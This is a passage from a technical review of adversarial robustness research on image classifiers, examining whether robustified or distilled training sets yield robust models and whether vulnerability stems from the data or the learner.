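The 2024 paper proved how robust the two kinds of classifier are, but only conjectured that training would produce them. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), Min and Vidal proved the robust half of the conjecture, showing that for p above 2, standard training without adversarial examples comes close to the best possible robustness. The proof assumes tight clusters with equal numbers of examples, small starting weights and a squared-error loss. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to become robust, while a network with p = 3 was nearly optimal.

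The evidence from real images is more limited. In the 2024 paper, a larger p made a small network more robust when it sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. It also helped on photographs from Caltech256, but the new network only classified the outputs of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-152. Both tasks were chosen to resemble the theory, with several natural groups inside each class. Neither result shows that raising p would make a deep network robust on CIFAR-10.

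Even when gradient descent favours a robust solution, it can approach that solution too slowly to be useful. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies about the simplest case possible, a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards the midpoint, the most robust position. But for almost all starting weights, the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

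The optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that stochastic gradient descent leads networks to rely on simpler features, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, leads them to learn a richer set from the same data.

### Robust features tend to come first

A different line of theory concerns when a network learns each feature. A very wide network trained with a small learning rate behaves like a fixed kernel method, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, comes from the network's gradients with respect to its weights. It splits into separate features, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. After training for a time t with learning rate η, the network has fitted this fraction of feature i on the training data:

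1 − e^(−ηλᵢt)

By the time a feature with eigenvalue 1 is 63% fitted, one with eigenvalue 0.1 is only 10% fitted.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that robust features mostly have the largest kernel eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. With longer training, it also learns useful non-robust features, which make it more accurate but less robust. If the same order holds on D_R, long training gives M_R time to learn any non-robust features left in the dataset.

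Stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem fully. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust features of a standard model's kernel, the resulting classifier wasn't robust. The kernels of real networks also change during training, so the fixed-kernel account is only an approximation.

### Learning methods that ignore non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues varied the learning method. Besides supervised and contrastive learning, they used masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

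They treat a feature g as a filter that turns an image into another image, such as one containing only robust or only non-robust features. For each learning method T, they train an encoder on the filtered images and fit a linear classifier to its output. The usefulness U(g, T) is the accuracy of that classifier on the test set. Because some methods do better than others even on ordinary images, they divide by the accuracy the same method reaches on the original data, and then take the worst result:

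cross-paradigm relative usefulness = min over T of U(g, T) / U(original images, T)

On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features taken from a supervised model and 0.791 for robust ones. For a method that reaches 90% accuracy on the original images, a ratio of 0.307 would mean about 28% accuracy, and guessing would give a ratio of 0.11. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion models. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively.

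Taking the minimum across methods is a much stricter standard than the 2019 definition of usefulness. A feature gets a low score if even one method ignores it, and adding methods can never raise the score. Contrastive learning often changes an image's colours at random, which teaches the encoder to ignore colour. Colour might then score badly even in a task like telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

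Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to backdoors, which is a fair criticism of defining these features by correlation alone. However, a backdoor predicts labels only in tampered data, whereas in the relabelling experiments, non-robust features predicted the classes of unaltered photographs.

The non-robust dataset also puts methods without labels at a disadvantage. An encoder that never sees the label "frog" is much more likely to represent the truck visible in the image than the faint frog pattern. The robust dataset avoids this problem because its images visibly match their labels. The low score partly reflects how faint the pattern is compared with the rest of the image.

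Still, the results are good evidence that a network's use of non-robust features depends on its learning objective. A supervised network learns to classify photographs from these images, while the other methods learn much less about the classes from the same images.

Li and colleagues define robustness the same way for every method, by attacking the encoder and linear classifier together. With CIFAR-10 images robustified using a supervised source model, the least robust method's robustness was 0.23% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255. With a source model trained by contrastive learning, the lowest figure was 1.16%. Robustified data therefore don't make every learner robust. The results are weaker evidence on whether supervised learning is better at using such data, because the supervised encoders kept only 3.52% and 2.21%. A smaller attack budget would leave more room for differences between the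 methods.

### Fixed and regenerated training data

In adversarial training, the attack recomputes the perturbed images against the current model at every step, so the images change during training, unlike those in a fixed dataset. The hundred-coordinate example shows why this difference matters.

The fragile learner there puts a weight of 3.33 on the first coordinate and none on the others. It scores 1 on every training example, so its logistic loss is 0.31. A robust learner that also scores 1 has the same loss, so the loss on the fixed data doesn't favor either one.

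Adversarial training attacks this learner before each update. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 changes the input from y·(0.3, 0.2, ..., 0.2) to y·(−0.2, 0.2, ..., 0.2), which lowers the score to −0.67 and raises the loss to 1.08. A gradient step on the perturbed input lowers the weight on the first coordinate and raises the weights on the other 99. If too much weight then builds up on another coordinate, the next attack will target it, and the resulting loss will penalise that weight.

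Saving the perturbed inputs and reusing them as a fixed dataset would lose this advantage. A new fragile learner could fit them by putting a weight of 5 on the second coordinate. An attack of 0.5 on that coordinate would then lower its score from 1 to −1.5. The learner could also give the first coordinate a weight of −5, which fits the saved inputs perfectly but misclassifies every clean input.

Implicit bias doesn't disappear in adversarial training, but it has fewer solutions to choose from. In this example, a linear learner that withstands the attack must satisfy

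y·(w·x) − 0.5·‖w‖₂ > 0

No single coordinate can satisfy this, so every remaining solution is robust to perturbations of 0.5, regardless of how the learner measures the size of its weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses which of such solutions gradient descent approaches in logistic regression with an ℓ∞ attacker, and finds that it converges towards the direction with the largest margin under attack.

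Ilyas and colleagues computed the fixed set of images in D_R from M_adv before M_R existed, so none of them could expose a weakness that M_R developed later. This would explain how an attacker limited to ℓ2 perturbations of only 0.25 could make M_R misclassify 22.7% of its training images. Adversarial training would have turned many of those failures into high-loss training examples.

Adversarial training may also change which features are available. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernels of ordinary-sized networks changed much faster under adversarial training than under standard training. The kernels acquired new robust features and gave them much more weight relative to the non-robust ones. A network trained on D_R learns from images that match the final result of this process, but its own training doesn't push its kernel to change in this way.

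Regenerating the examples has limits too, because the attacks use only training images. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set but falls on the test set. It describes adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. At a constant learning rate, the two stay roughly balanced. When the learning rate drops, as it does in most training schedules, the trainer can memorise the attacker's perturbations.

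Researchers saved adversarial examples that had fooled a network after 60 epochs. Without a drop in the learning rate, the network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly much later in training, but after a drop it classified most of them correctly.

Such memorisation can teach the network something false, much like the weight of −5 above. Suppose an attack adds a deer pattern to a cat image, and the network memorises the result as a cat. It may then associate the deer pattern with cats, which makes real deer easier to attack. As this explanation would predict, Wang and colleagues found that when attacks had often turned one class into another on the training images before the learning rate dropped, the reverse error became more common on test images afterwards. Strengthening the attacker after the drop, or reducing the learning rate less sharply, made the overfitting much milder.

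## Datasets optimised directly for robustness

Ilyas and colleagues built robustness into D_R only indirectly, through the source model, so M_R's weakness could be a fault of that one construction. A more direct approach is to look for the training set D whose model does best under attack:

min over D of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_D, x + δ, y) ]

Here f_D is the model that standard training produces from D, while x and y are ordinary images and labels. This is the adversarial training objective, except that it is optimised over the training images instead of the weights.

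Gradient descent on this objective requires knowing how a small change to one training image alters the finished model. Training takes tens of thousands of steps, and storing them all in memory to differentiate through them is impractical. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid doing so.

### Kernel regression in place of training

Tsilivis and colleagues based adv-KIP on Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), an existing method for shrinking datasets. Both methods replace the network with its neural tangent kernel, because kernel regression gives the trained model in a single formula:

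f_D(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

X contains the training images and Y contains their labels. K(x, X) lists the similarities between x and each training image, and K(X, X) lists the similarities between the training images themselves. Because there is no training loop, the derivative with respect to X can be computed with ordinary calculus.

On CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 40,000 labelled training images. These are the images to rewrite.
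2. Draw a batch of ordinary training images and attack them with PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255, using the formula as the model.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked batch, and change the 40,000 images and their labels slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to a few hundred rounds, stopping when accuracy under attack on held-out images no longer rises.

A case with two pixels and one training image shows what step 3 does. With the dot product as the similarity of two images, a training image s with label 1 gives a test image x the score f(x) = (s·x)/(s·s). If s and x are both (1, 0.2), the clean score is 1, and an attacker who can lower each pixel by 0.4 reduces it to 0.54. Changing s to (1, 0) raises the attacked score to 0.60, so gradient descent moves the weak pixel of s towards 0, as one would hope.

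The loss can also fall without changing any of the model's answers. Changing s again, to (0.6, 0), only multiplies every score by the same constant, but this raises the attacked score to exactly 1 and makes the loss zero. Large scores also cause gradient masking.

Kernel regression on the rewritten CIFAR-10 images reached 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% under PGD. This robustness depended on including the attack in the objective. With 10,000 images from the original KIP method, which omits it, clean accuracy was 54.04%, but even the one-step attack reduced it to 0.10%.

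Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the rewritten images. The last column gives results for the same networks after adversarial training on the original data.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple CNN | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 24.09% |
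| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

The same happened with handwritten digits, where a CNN scored about 97% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

The networks aren't robust, and PGD fails to reveal this because of gradient masking, as with D_R. The simple CNN kept 66.33% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.03% under Square Attack. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that the kernel's gradients shrank as the images changed, so the optimisation seems to have defeated the attack in step 2 partly by masking gradients.

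Using the DLR loss from AutoAttack in step 2 did not prevent this. The simple CNN still scored 64.88% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Replacing the loss in step 3 with TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy, raised VGG11's accuracy under AutoAttack to only 3.58%. Since large scores in the kernel don't weaken the DLR attack, much of the masking probably arises later, when the networks train on the images.

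It is harder to say why the networks aren't robust. The kernel may never have been robust, or it may have been robust in a way that didn't carry over to a different architecture. AutoAttack results for the kernel would help to tell which, but Tsilivis and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD results for it.

At smaller perturbation budgets, some of the robustness is real. Under AutoAttack at ℓ2 64/255, VGG11 kept 31.41% accuracy, slightly more than the 26.33% it reached when trained on the released D_R. But ResNet20 kept only 0.69%, compared with 7.21% when trained on D_R.

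### One training step at a time

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, use a real network and approximate the effect of training by a single step. They start with a copy of the training set, and for each batch they

1. update the network once on the rewritten images,
2. attack the original images with PGD against the updated network, and
3. move each rewritten pixel by up to 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the network's loss on the attacked originals.

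The labels stay fixed. Each dataset is tested by fine-tuning a network that has already had standard training on the original images. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. The original images and the released D_R are the same for every budget, but the other datasets were made separately for each one.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean, 2/255 test | Robust, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 test | Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
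| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.23% | 6.28% | 93.23% | 0.02% |
| Adversarial examples for a robust network | 86.06% | 10.51% | 85.83% | 0.21% |
| Released D_R | 77.53% | 36.36% | 78.61% | 14.56% |
| Adversarial examples for a standard network | 84.66% | 48.21% | 80.48% | 17.86% |
| Optimised images | 87.19% | 54.74% | 85.55% | 26.79% |

These are the best AutoAttack results at 4/255 reported for a fixed CIFAR-10 training set among the studies covered here. Training on the optimised images gave robust accuracy of 59.52% at ℓ2 0.25 and 27.35% at ℓ2 0.5. A set a tenth of the usual size still gave 42.61% at ℓ2 0.25, with 81.50% clean accuracy.

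The fourth row, which deserves more discussion than the paper gives it, shows that saving the adversarial examples for a standard network, with their correct labels, already gives 48.21% at 2/255. The optimisation adds only 6.5 points. Unlike the saved adversarial examples in the previous section's linear example, these remain somewhat useful, perhaps because the network being fine-tuned still has the weaknesses they expose. Adversarial examples for a robust network expose different weaknesses and hardly help.

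That explanation is also a problem for the optimised images, because the optimisation too starts from a classifier's weights, and the images may work partly as corrections to a similar network. Wu, Li and colleagues varied the starting weights on handwritten digits and found that the robustness carried over, but those networks were also fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch.

They also prove that their objective yields a robust dataset for the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. The solution replaces every weak coordinate with a constant, which works only because the robust feature has its own coordinate.

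### Datasets of a few hundred images

Most recent work on robust training sets is in dataset distillation, which produces very small synthetic sets. For example, a CIFAR-10 set with 50 images per class has 500 images in total.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, avoid attacks altogether. Their method, GUARD, penalises curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes:

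L(x) + λ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The vector z is the gradient scaled to length 1, h is a step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. GUARD adds this penalty to the first stage of SRe²L, which trains a model on the original data. The later stages, which optimise synthetic images to match that model and then label them with a model's probabilities, are unchanged. GUARD is thus closer to D_R than to adv-KIP, since it makes a source model more robust in the hope that the synthetic images will pass on that robustness.

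Their derivation bounds the loss under a perturbation of length ρ by the clean loss, a gradient term proportional to ρ and a curvature term proportional to ρ². They drop the gradient term, arguing that gradients are small when the loss is convex. This is a strange choice because the loss of a deep network isn't convex in its input, and because ρ is much larger than ρ² for small budgets. The curvature penalty still worked better in practice. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten easy classes, it gave 19.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with 10 images per class, compared with at most 16.87% for a gradient penalty and 4.99% for plain SRe²L.

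The attack budget was only 1/255. With 100 images per class, GUARD reached 83.39% clean accuracy and 64.84% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.83% and 17.93% for SRe²L. But GUARD's accuracy was lower under 100-step PGD (57.50%) than under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy was even higher under PGD (46.88%) than on clean images (30.95%), so at least some of these measurements are faulty.

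The newest method, C²R, comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*. It concentrates on the images closest to failure. An image's robust margin is the smallest lead that the right class keeps over the best wrong class under any permitted perturbation, so a negative margin means that some attack succeeds. C²R estimates the margins with a fast version of PGD and processes the images with the smallest margins first. Its objective is

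(1 − η) · L_class + η · L_contrast

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second rewards a network for representing an attacked image like other images of its class and unlike images of other classes. The weight η is 0.4 for small sets and 0.6 for sets with 50 images per class.

Li, Ma and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 points over earlier robust methods. The gain looks much smaller in their AutoAttack results. The table compares C²R on CIFAR-10 with D⁴M, which generates images with a diffusion model and has no robustness objective.

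| Method | Images | Clean | One-step, 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D⁴M | 100 | 48.16% | 22.07% | 20.14% | 18.51% | 5.07% |
| C²R | 100 | 48.31% | 28.24% | 29.12% | 18.95% | 2.31% |
| D⁴M | 500 | 69.81% | 27.13% | 23.08% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
| C²R | 500 | 64.73% | 27.53% | 27.04% | 22.49% | 3.56% |

With 100 images, C²R leads by nine points under PGD but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. PGD is also slightly less effective against it than the one-step attack, which is a common sign of gradient masking. Much of C²R's gain is therefore probably the same false robustness that adv-KIP produced, on a smaller scale. At 8/255, the 500-image version kept 2.58% accuracy under PGD and 0.17% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

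### Are smaller datasets more robust?

Distillation reportedly gives some robustness even when robustness is not an objective. In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) train a network from random weights on each distilled set and attack it on the ordinary test images. They conclude that networks trained on distilled sets are generally more robust than those trained on the original data, and that small distilled sets often give more robustness than larger ones. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, repeats the second finding as an inverse relationship between robustness and the number of images per class.

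This depends heavily on the measure. The benchmark's drop rate, one of its measures, is the fraction of clean accuracy lost under attack. According to the figures in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, the accuracy of a network trained on ten CIFAR-10 images from SRe²L falls from 13.49% to 7.17% under PGD at 2/255, a drop rate of 47%. With 500 images, accuracy falls from 63.28% to 16.12%, a drop rate of 75%. The larger set is therefore worse by drop rate, although its robust accuracy is more than twice as high.

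*BEARD* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested six distillation methods, mostly at 8/255 and with AutoAttack among the attacks. It also found that robustness falls as sets grow, but its score has a similar problem. The score is based on the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. If one model's accuracy falls from 30% to 0% and another's from 90% to 40%, the shares are 30% and 50%. The robustness ratio is 100 × (1 − share / largest share), so the first model scores 40 and the second scores 0, even though the second is more accurate under attack. The overall index also factors in how long the attacks take.

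Robust accuracy itself can also fall as the set grows. C²R's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 drops from 13.36% with one image per class to 3.56% with fifty. Even 13.36% is a weak result, because a classifier that always predicted the same class would score 10% at any perturbation budget.

In *BEARD*, adversarial training on the distilled sets raised the robustness index further, though models trained on the full-size data gained more from it. Attacks regenerated during training therefore add to whatever robustness the fixed distilled images provide.

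### What a positive result would have to show

None of the four methods comes with a fully adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker studies the finished model and designs an attack for it. AutoAttack is not adaptive in this sense, and most of these papers use it only at small budgets.

| Method | AutoAttack budgets (ℓ∞) | Training on the dataset | Architectures not used in the optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
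| adv-KIP | 4/255 and 8/255 | Ordinary loss, learned labels | Four networks, all below 1% at 8/255 |
| Robust dataset learning | 2/255 and 4/255 | Fine-tuning of a standard network | ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, some transfer at 2/255 |
| GUARD | 1/255 | Labels are a model's probabilities | Main tests use ResNet-18 throughout |
| C²R | 1/255 to 4/255 | Follows the *DD-RobustBench* protocol | Left for future work |

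The third column matters because the claim is about ordinary training. Learned labels and a model's probabilities carry information that the original labels don't, much like the leak Wallace described. Fine-tuning adds a particular set of starting weights. These weights may matter little for some datasets. D_R gave 14.56% at 4/255 with fine-tuning, and a separately built D_R gave 12.37% from scratch with flips and crops. But nobody optimised D_R for the network it would fine-tune.

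A convincing positive result would start with a fixed set of images with ordinary labels. Randomly initialised networks, including some unlike the one used to build the set, would train on it with settings chosen for clean accuracy. They would then reach most of the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks of the same kind at ℓ∞ 8/255, under both AutoAttack and attacks designed for them. For the small networks in the adv-KIP experiments, that means a robust accuracy of roughly 19% to 35%.

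No current result comes close to showing that training on such a dataset gives robustness at 8/255. The four methods either fail at this budget or don't report AutoAttack results for it. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to D_R, but four methods are too few to show that no dataset could work. The images from *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* are the best candidate for a further test, and it would take little compute to train a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 on them from scratch and run AutoAttack at 8/255.

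## Is vulnerability a property of the dataset?

The failure of all these datasets at 8/255 bears on the claim that started this line of work. Ilyas and colleagues concluded from D_R that adversarial vulnerability "is also a property of the dataset", and in an appendix they call it "mainly" one. Their argument has three premises:

1. D_R keeps the robust features of the original data and makes every other feature useless for predicting the label.
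2. Standard training on D_R gives a robust model.
3. The training procedure is the same one that gives a fragile model on the original data.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that the vulnerability comes from the data. Later work has weakened the premises behind this conclusion, but the conclusion depends on them less than it seems to.

### Did D_R lose its non-robust features?

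Vulnerability is probably not a property of the dataset. Removing non-robust features completely may be impossible, as in the hundred-coordinate example, and most of the attacks that fool M_R at 8/255 also affect its sibling networks.

The best reply is that D_R only has to weaken the non-robust features relative to the robust ones. If standard training on D_R then gives a more robust model, those features were probably responsible for some of the original vulnerability. The claim that data matter at all doesn't depend on D_R weakening those features, because robustness rose when the images changed and the training didn't. The premise that it weakens them only helps to identify what in the images made the difference.

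The evidence from D_R is weaker than it looks, because the rewriting also made the images resemble prototypes of their classes. Prototypes might give a more robust model even with their non-robust features intact. The D_NR control can't rule this out, because its images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A better control would add a small perturbation to each D_R image that makes a standard network more confident of the correct label. The images would look the same but would again have strong non-robust features. If a network trained on them lacked M_R's robustness, those features would be the likely reason.

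### Is the model trained on D_R robust?

Vulnerability is not a property of the dataset at the usual ℓ∞ budget, as Tsilivis and colleagues showed with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues tested several learning methods with reliable attacks and concluded that the robustified dataset D_R gives a false sense of robustness. They say this raises the question of whether robust features exist in real datasets at all.

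That goes too far. Li and colleagues' own supervised networks, trained on D_R, kept some robustness under AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5, whereas standard training on the original images leaves none. Robust features also exist wherever a robust classifier does. Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes outputs +1 or −1 equally often and has 70% robust accuracy. Under the worst attack, the product of label and output is +1 on 70% of inputs and −1 on the other 30%, which averages 0.4. The output is therefore a 0.4-robustly useful feature. Adversarial training produces such classifiers, so the only doubt is whether a fixed set of images can make standard training use the same features.

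The premise therefore holds if "robust" is changed to "more robust", but "mainly" is then hard to defend. In Crawford and colleagues' results at 3/255, replacing the original images with D_R raises robust accuracy by 38.5 points, and replacing standard training with adversarial training raises it by 79.5. At 8/255 the gains are 1.3 and 60.9 points. A better dataset might do more, so these numbers don't show that the vulnerability comes mainly from the learner either.

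### Did the training stay the same?

M_R starts from random weights and trains without access to the source model, so whatever makes it more robust has to come from the images in D_R. Ilyas and colleagues needed adversarial training to build D_R, so one could say that they moved the robust training to an earlier stage, but how they found the images doesn't change the images' effect on a network.

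They also tuned the learning rate, batch size and use of augmentation separately for each dataset. Augmentation alone can more than double the robustness that D_R gives, so "unchanged" is a slight exaggeration. The exaggeration matters little here, because augmentation does not make a standard model robust on the original images.

The argument's main weakness is that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Changing the data while keeping the training fixed can show that the data affect vulnerability, but not that the training has no effect. By the same reasoning, one could keep CIFAR-10 fixed, switch from standard to adversarial training, see robust accuracy rise even more, and conclude that vulnerability comes from the training procedure.

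Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, writing that their findings "do not preclude the possibility of adversarial vulnerability also arising from other phenomena". In their later reply, Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset" among the claims they did not intend to make. They add that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

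Engstrom and colleagues defend a narrower claim, that the ingredients of standard training people had blamed for vulnerability, such as ResNets, stochastic gradient descent or batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training), don't make models vulnerable on every dataset. They present D_R as a counterexample, because M_R's training includes all of these ingredients and M_R would be vulnerable if any of them had that effect. The counterexample works at ℓ2 0.25, where M_R is substantially robust, but not at ℓ∞ 8/255, where M_R is vulnerable.

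### What the claim could mean

"A property of the dataset" could stand for any of these claims:

- The data alone fix how robust a model will be, whatever the learner.
- With the learner held fixed, changing the data changes robustness.
- Robustness belongs to the pair of data and learner, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

"Learner" here means everything in the training setup except the supplied images and labels, including the architecture, the loss, any augmentation and any attacks used during training.

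The data alone do not determine how robust a model is, as the comparison of standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows. The 2019 paper itself includes a counterexample, a task with two input coordinates that many classifiers solve perfectly. Standard training finds one of these classifiers that is not robust, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly robust.

A network can be vulnerable without being trained on any dataset. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples, and that an efficient search finds them. These networks are untrained, so the attack changes an arbitrary answer rather than a correct one. Gorton and Lewis have since argued that superposition, which depends on how a network stores features, may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability.

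What the data can do is set an upper limit. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) calculate such a limit for imaginary data that fill the whole space of possible images evenly, with ten equally common classes. They use a known theorem about the unit cube. If a region covers a share P of the cube, and P is at least one half, then the points within an ℓ2 distance ε of the region cover at least

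Φ( ε√(2π) + Φ⁻¹(P) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any one class, the other nine cover 0.9 of the cube, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With ε = 0.5, the sum in the brackets is 2.53, and Φ of that is 0.994. At most 0.6% of the cube therefore belongs to this class and is out of the attacker's reach. Over ten classes that makes at most 6%, so even a classifier with no errors on clean images fails under attack on at least 94% of them. No learner can do anything about this.

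Photographs are spread unevenly through the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one class lie in a small part of that space. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured distances in four image datasets and found that, apart from a handful of very noisy examples, images from different classes were 3 to 7 times the usual attack budget apart. A rule that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset would classify these images correctly even under attack, because the attacker can't move any of them halfway to another class.

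That rule requires the labels of the test images, so its existence doesn't mean that a learner could find a robust classifier from training images alone. But the distances between the classes don't rule out a robust classifier at the usual perturbation budgets.

### Changing images without changing their meaning

The claim that data matter when the learner stays fixed has good support apart from D_R. Ding and colleagues start from the fact that a one-to-one rearrangement of the inputs can't change the lowest possible clean error, because a classifier could undo the rearrangement first. It can, however, change the lowest possible robust error.

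For example, suppose images fill the cube evenly and the label depends on whether the first pixel value is above one half. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ε can change the answer only if that value is within ε of one half, which is true for a fraction 2ε of the images, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255. If the images are rearranged so that the label depends on whether the sum of all d values is above d/2, the attacker can shift the sum by moving every value at once. The robust error is then at least 1 − 1/(4dε²), which is 92% for images of CIFAR-10's size at the same ε.

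They then tested the effect on real images, training and testing on the same altered versions. On CIFAR-10 they applied "saturation", which replaces each pixel value x by

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and higher values of p push pixels towards 0 or 1. At p = 16, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.91. The pictures look garish but remain easy to recognise, and the clean accuracy of standard training hardly changes up to p = 16.

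The robust accuracy of adversarially trained models, however, changed a great deal. Under PGD at 8/255, it rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% at p = 16, while the same models' clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. At p = 1, which pulls pixels towards grey, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Even brightness changes like those between camera exposures altered robustness noticeably.

PGD can overestimate robustness, but Ding and colleagues also trained networks with a method that proves an upper bound on the robust error without relying on any attack. For handwritten digits, the bound was 37.70%. It fell to 3.00%, with 97.65% clean accuracy, after they rounded every pixel to 0 or 1.

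Part of the explanation is that saturation moves the classes further apart while the attacker's budget stays the same. If pixels are rounded to 0 or 1, for example, an attacker with the usual budget for handwritten digits, 0.3, can't move a pixel past 0.5, so a network can recover the original image by rounding again. But robustness still differed when Ding and colleagues matched the distances. They shrank the contrast of ordinary and rounded digits to match the average distance between classes in a blurred version, and 91.3% of predictions withstood the attack on the blurred digits, 94.6% on the ordinary ones and 98.6% on the rounded ones.

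As Ilyas and colleagues point out, these experiments can't replace D_R because it is unclear how such models would do on the standard test set. Saturating ordinary photographs before classifying them wouldn't make the models robust on those photographs, because an attacker could raise a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52, within a budget of 8/255, and saturation at p = 16 would enlarge that change to one from 0.19 to 0.83.

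### Training images that undermine adversarial training

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tried to sabotage adversarial training by changing only the training images, and tested on ordinary ones. They moved each CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 in the direction that made a slightly robust network more confident of the correct label. The labels stayed correct, and the images became easier to classify.

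The artificial task from the first section shows why this is harmful. Its weak coordinates have a mean of 0.2y, and the attacker can shift them by 0.4. Suppose a saboteur moves them by 0.4 towards the right answer in the training data, raising their mean to 0.6y. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 reduces the mean only to 0.2y, so the weak coordinates still seem reliable under attack, and the learner uses them. On ordinary test data, the same attack moves their mean from 0.2y to −0.2y. A training budget of 0.6 would have reduced the mean of the strengthened coordinates to zero, and the learner would have ignored them.

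Tao and colleagues prove this for a very similar task, and also show that doubling the training attacker's budget is always enough. The sabotaged image and any attacked version of the original are each at most ε from the original, so they are at most 2ε from each other. A training attacker with a budget of 2ε can therefore reach every image the test attacker can.

The results for a ResNet-18 with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 are as follows.

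| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Perturbed | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Perturbed | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The perturbed images lowered robust accuracy by 11.6 points, and by 15 points on SVHN. Images made with a ResNet-18 also lowered the robustness of five other architectures by 12 to 14 points under PGD.

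These results are better evidence about non-robust features than D_R is, because the images barely changed. The direction of the change also mattered. When Tao and colleagues used the same network to perturb SVHN images, robust accuracy fell from 50.50% to 42.48% if they perturbed the images away from the correct label, and to 35.43% if they perturbed them towards it. According to their theory, perturbing images away from the label does no harm, so the theory isn't the full explanation.

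The last row of the table is evidence that robustness depends on both the dataset and the learner. The same images that undermine one learner do much less damage to another that differs only in its training budget. There is no matching result for original images at 14/255, so it isn't clear whether the larger budget removes the damage or merely compensates for it. The interaction is even clearer in clean accuracy, which the perturbed images raise by about 6 points for adversarial training at 8/255 but lower from 94.23% to 75.92% for standard training.

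The claim about the pair is not trivial, even if everything in machine learning depends on both data and learner, because it affects what "mainly" can mean. If the effect of the data depends on the learner, there is no single share of the vulnerability due to the data. The share also depends on the attacker, as in the comparison of D_R with adversarial training at 3/255 and 8/255.

The theoretical part of the 2019 paper makes the attacker's role explicit. Ilyas and colleagues study two classes with normally distributed inputs and a learner that recovers the true means and variances. The extra loss from an attack is then

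Σ ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − d

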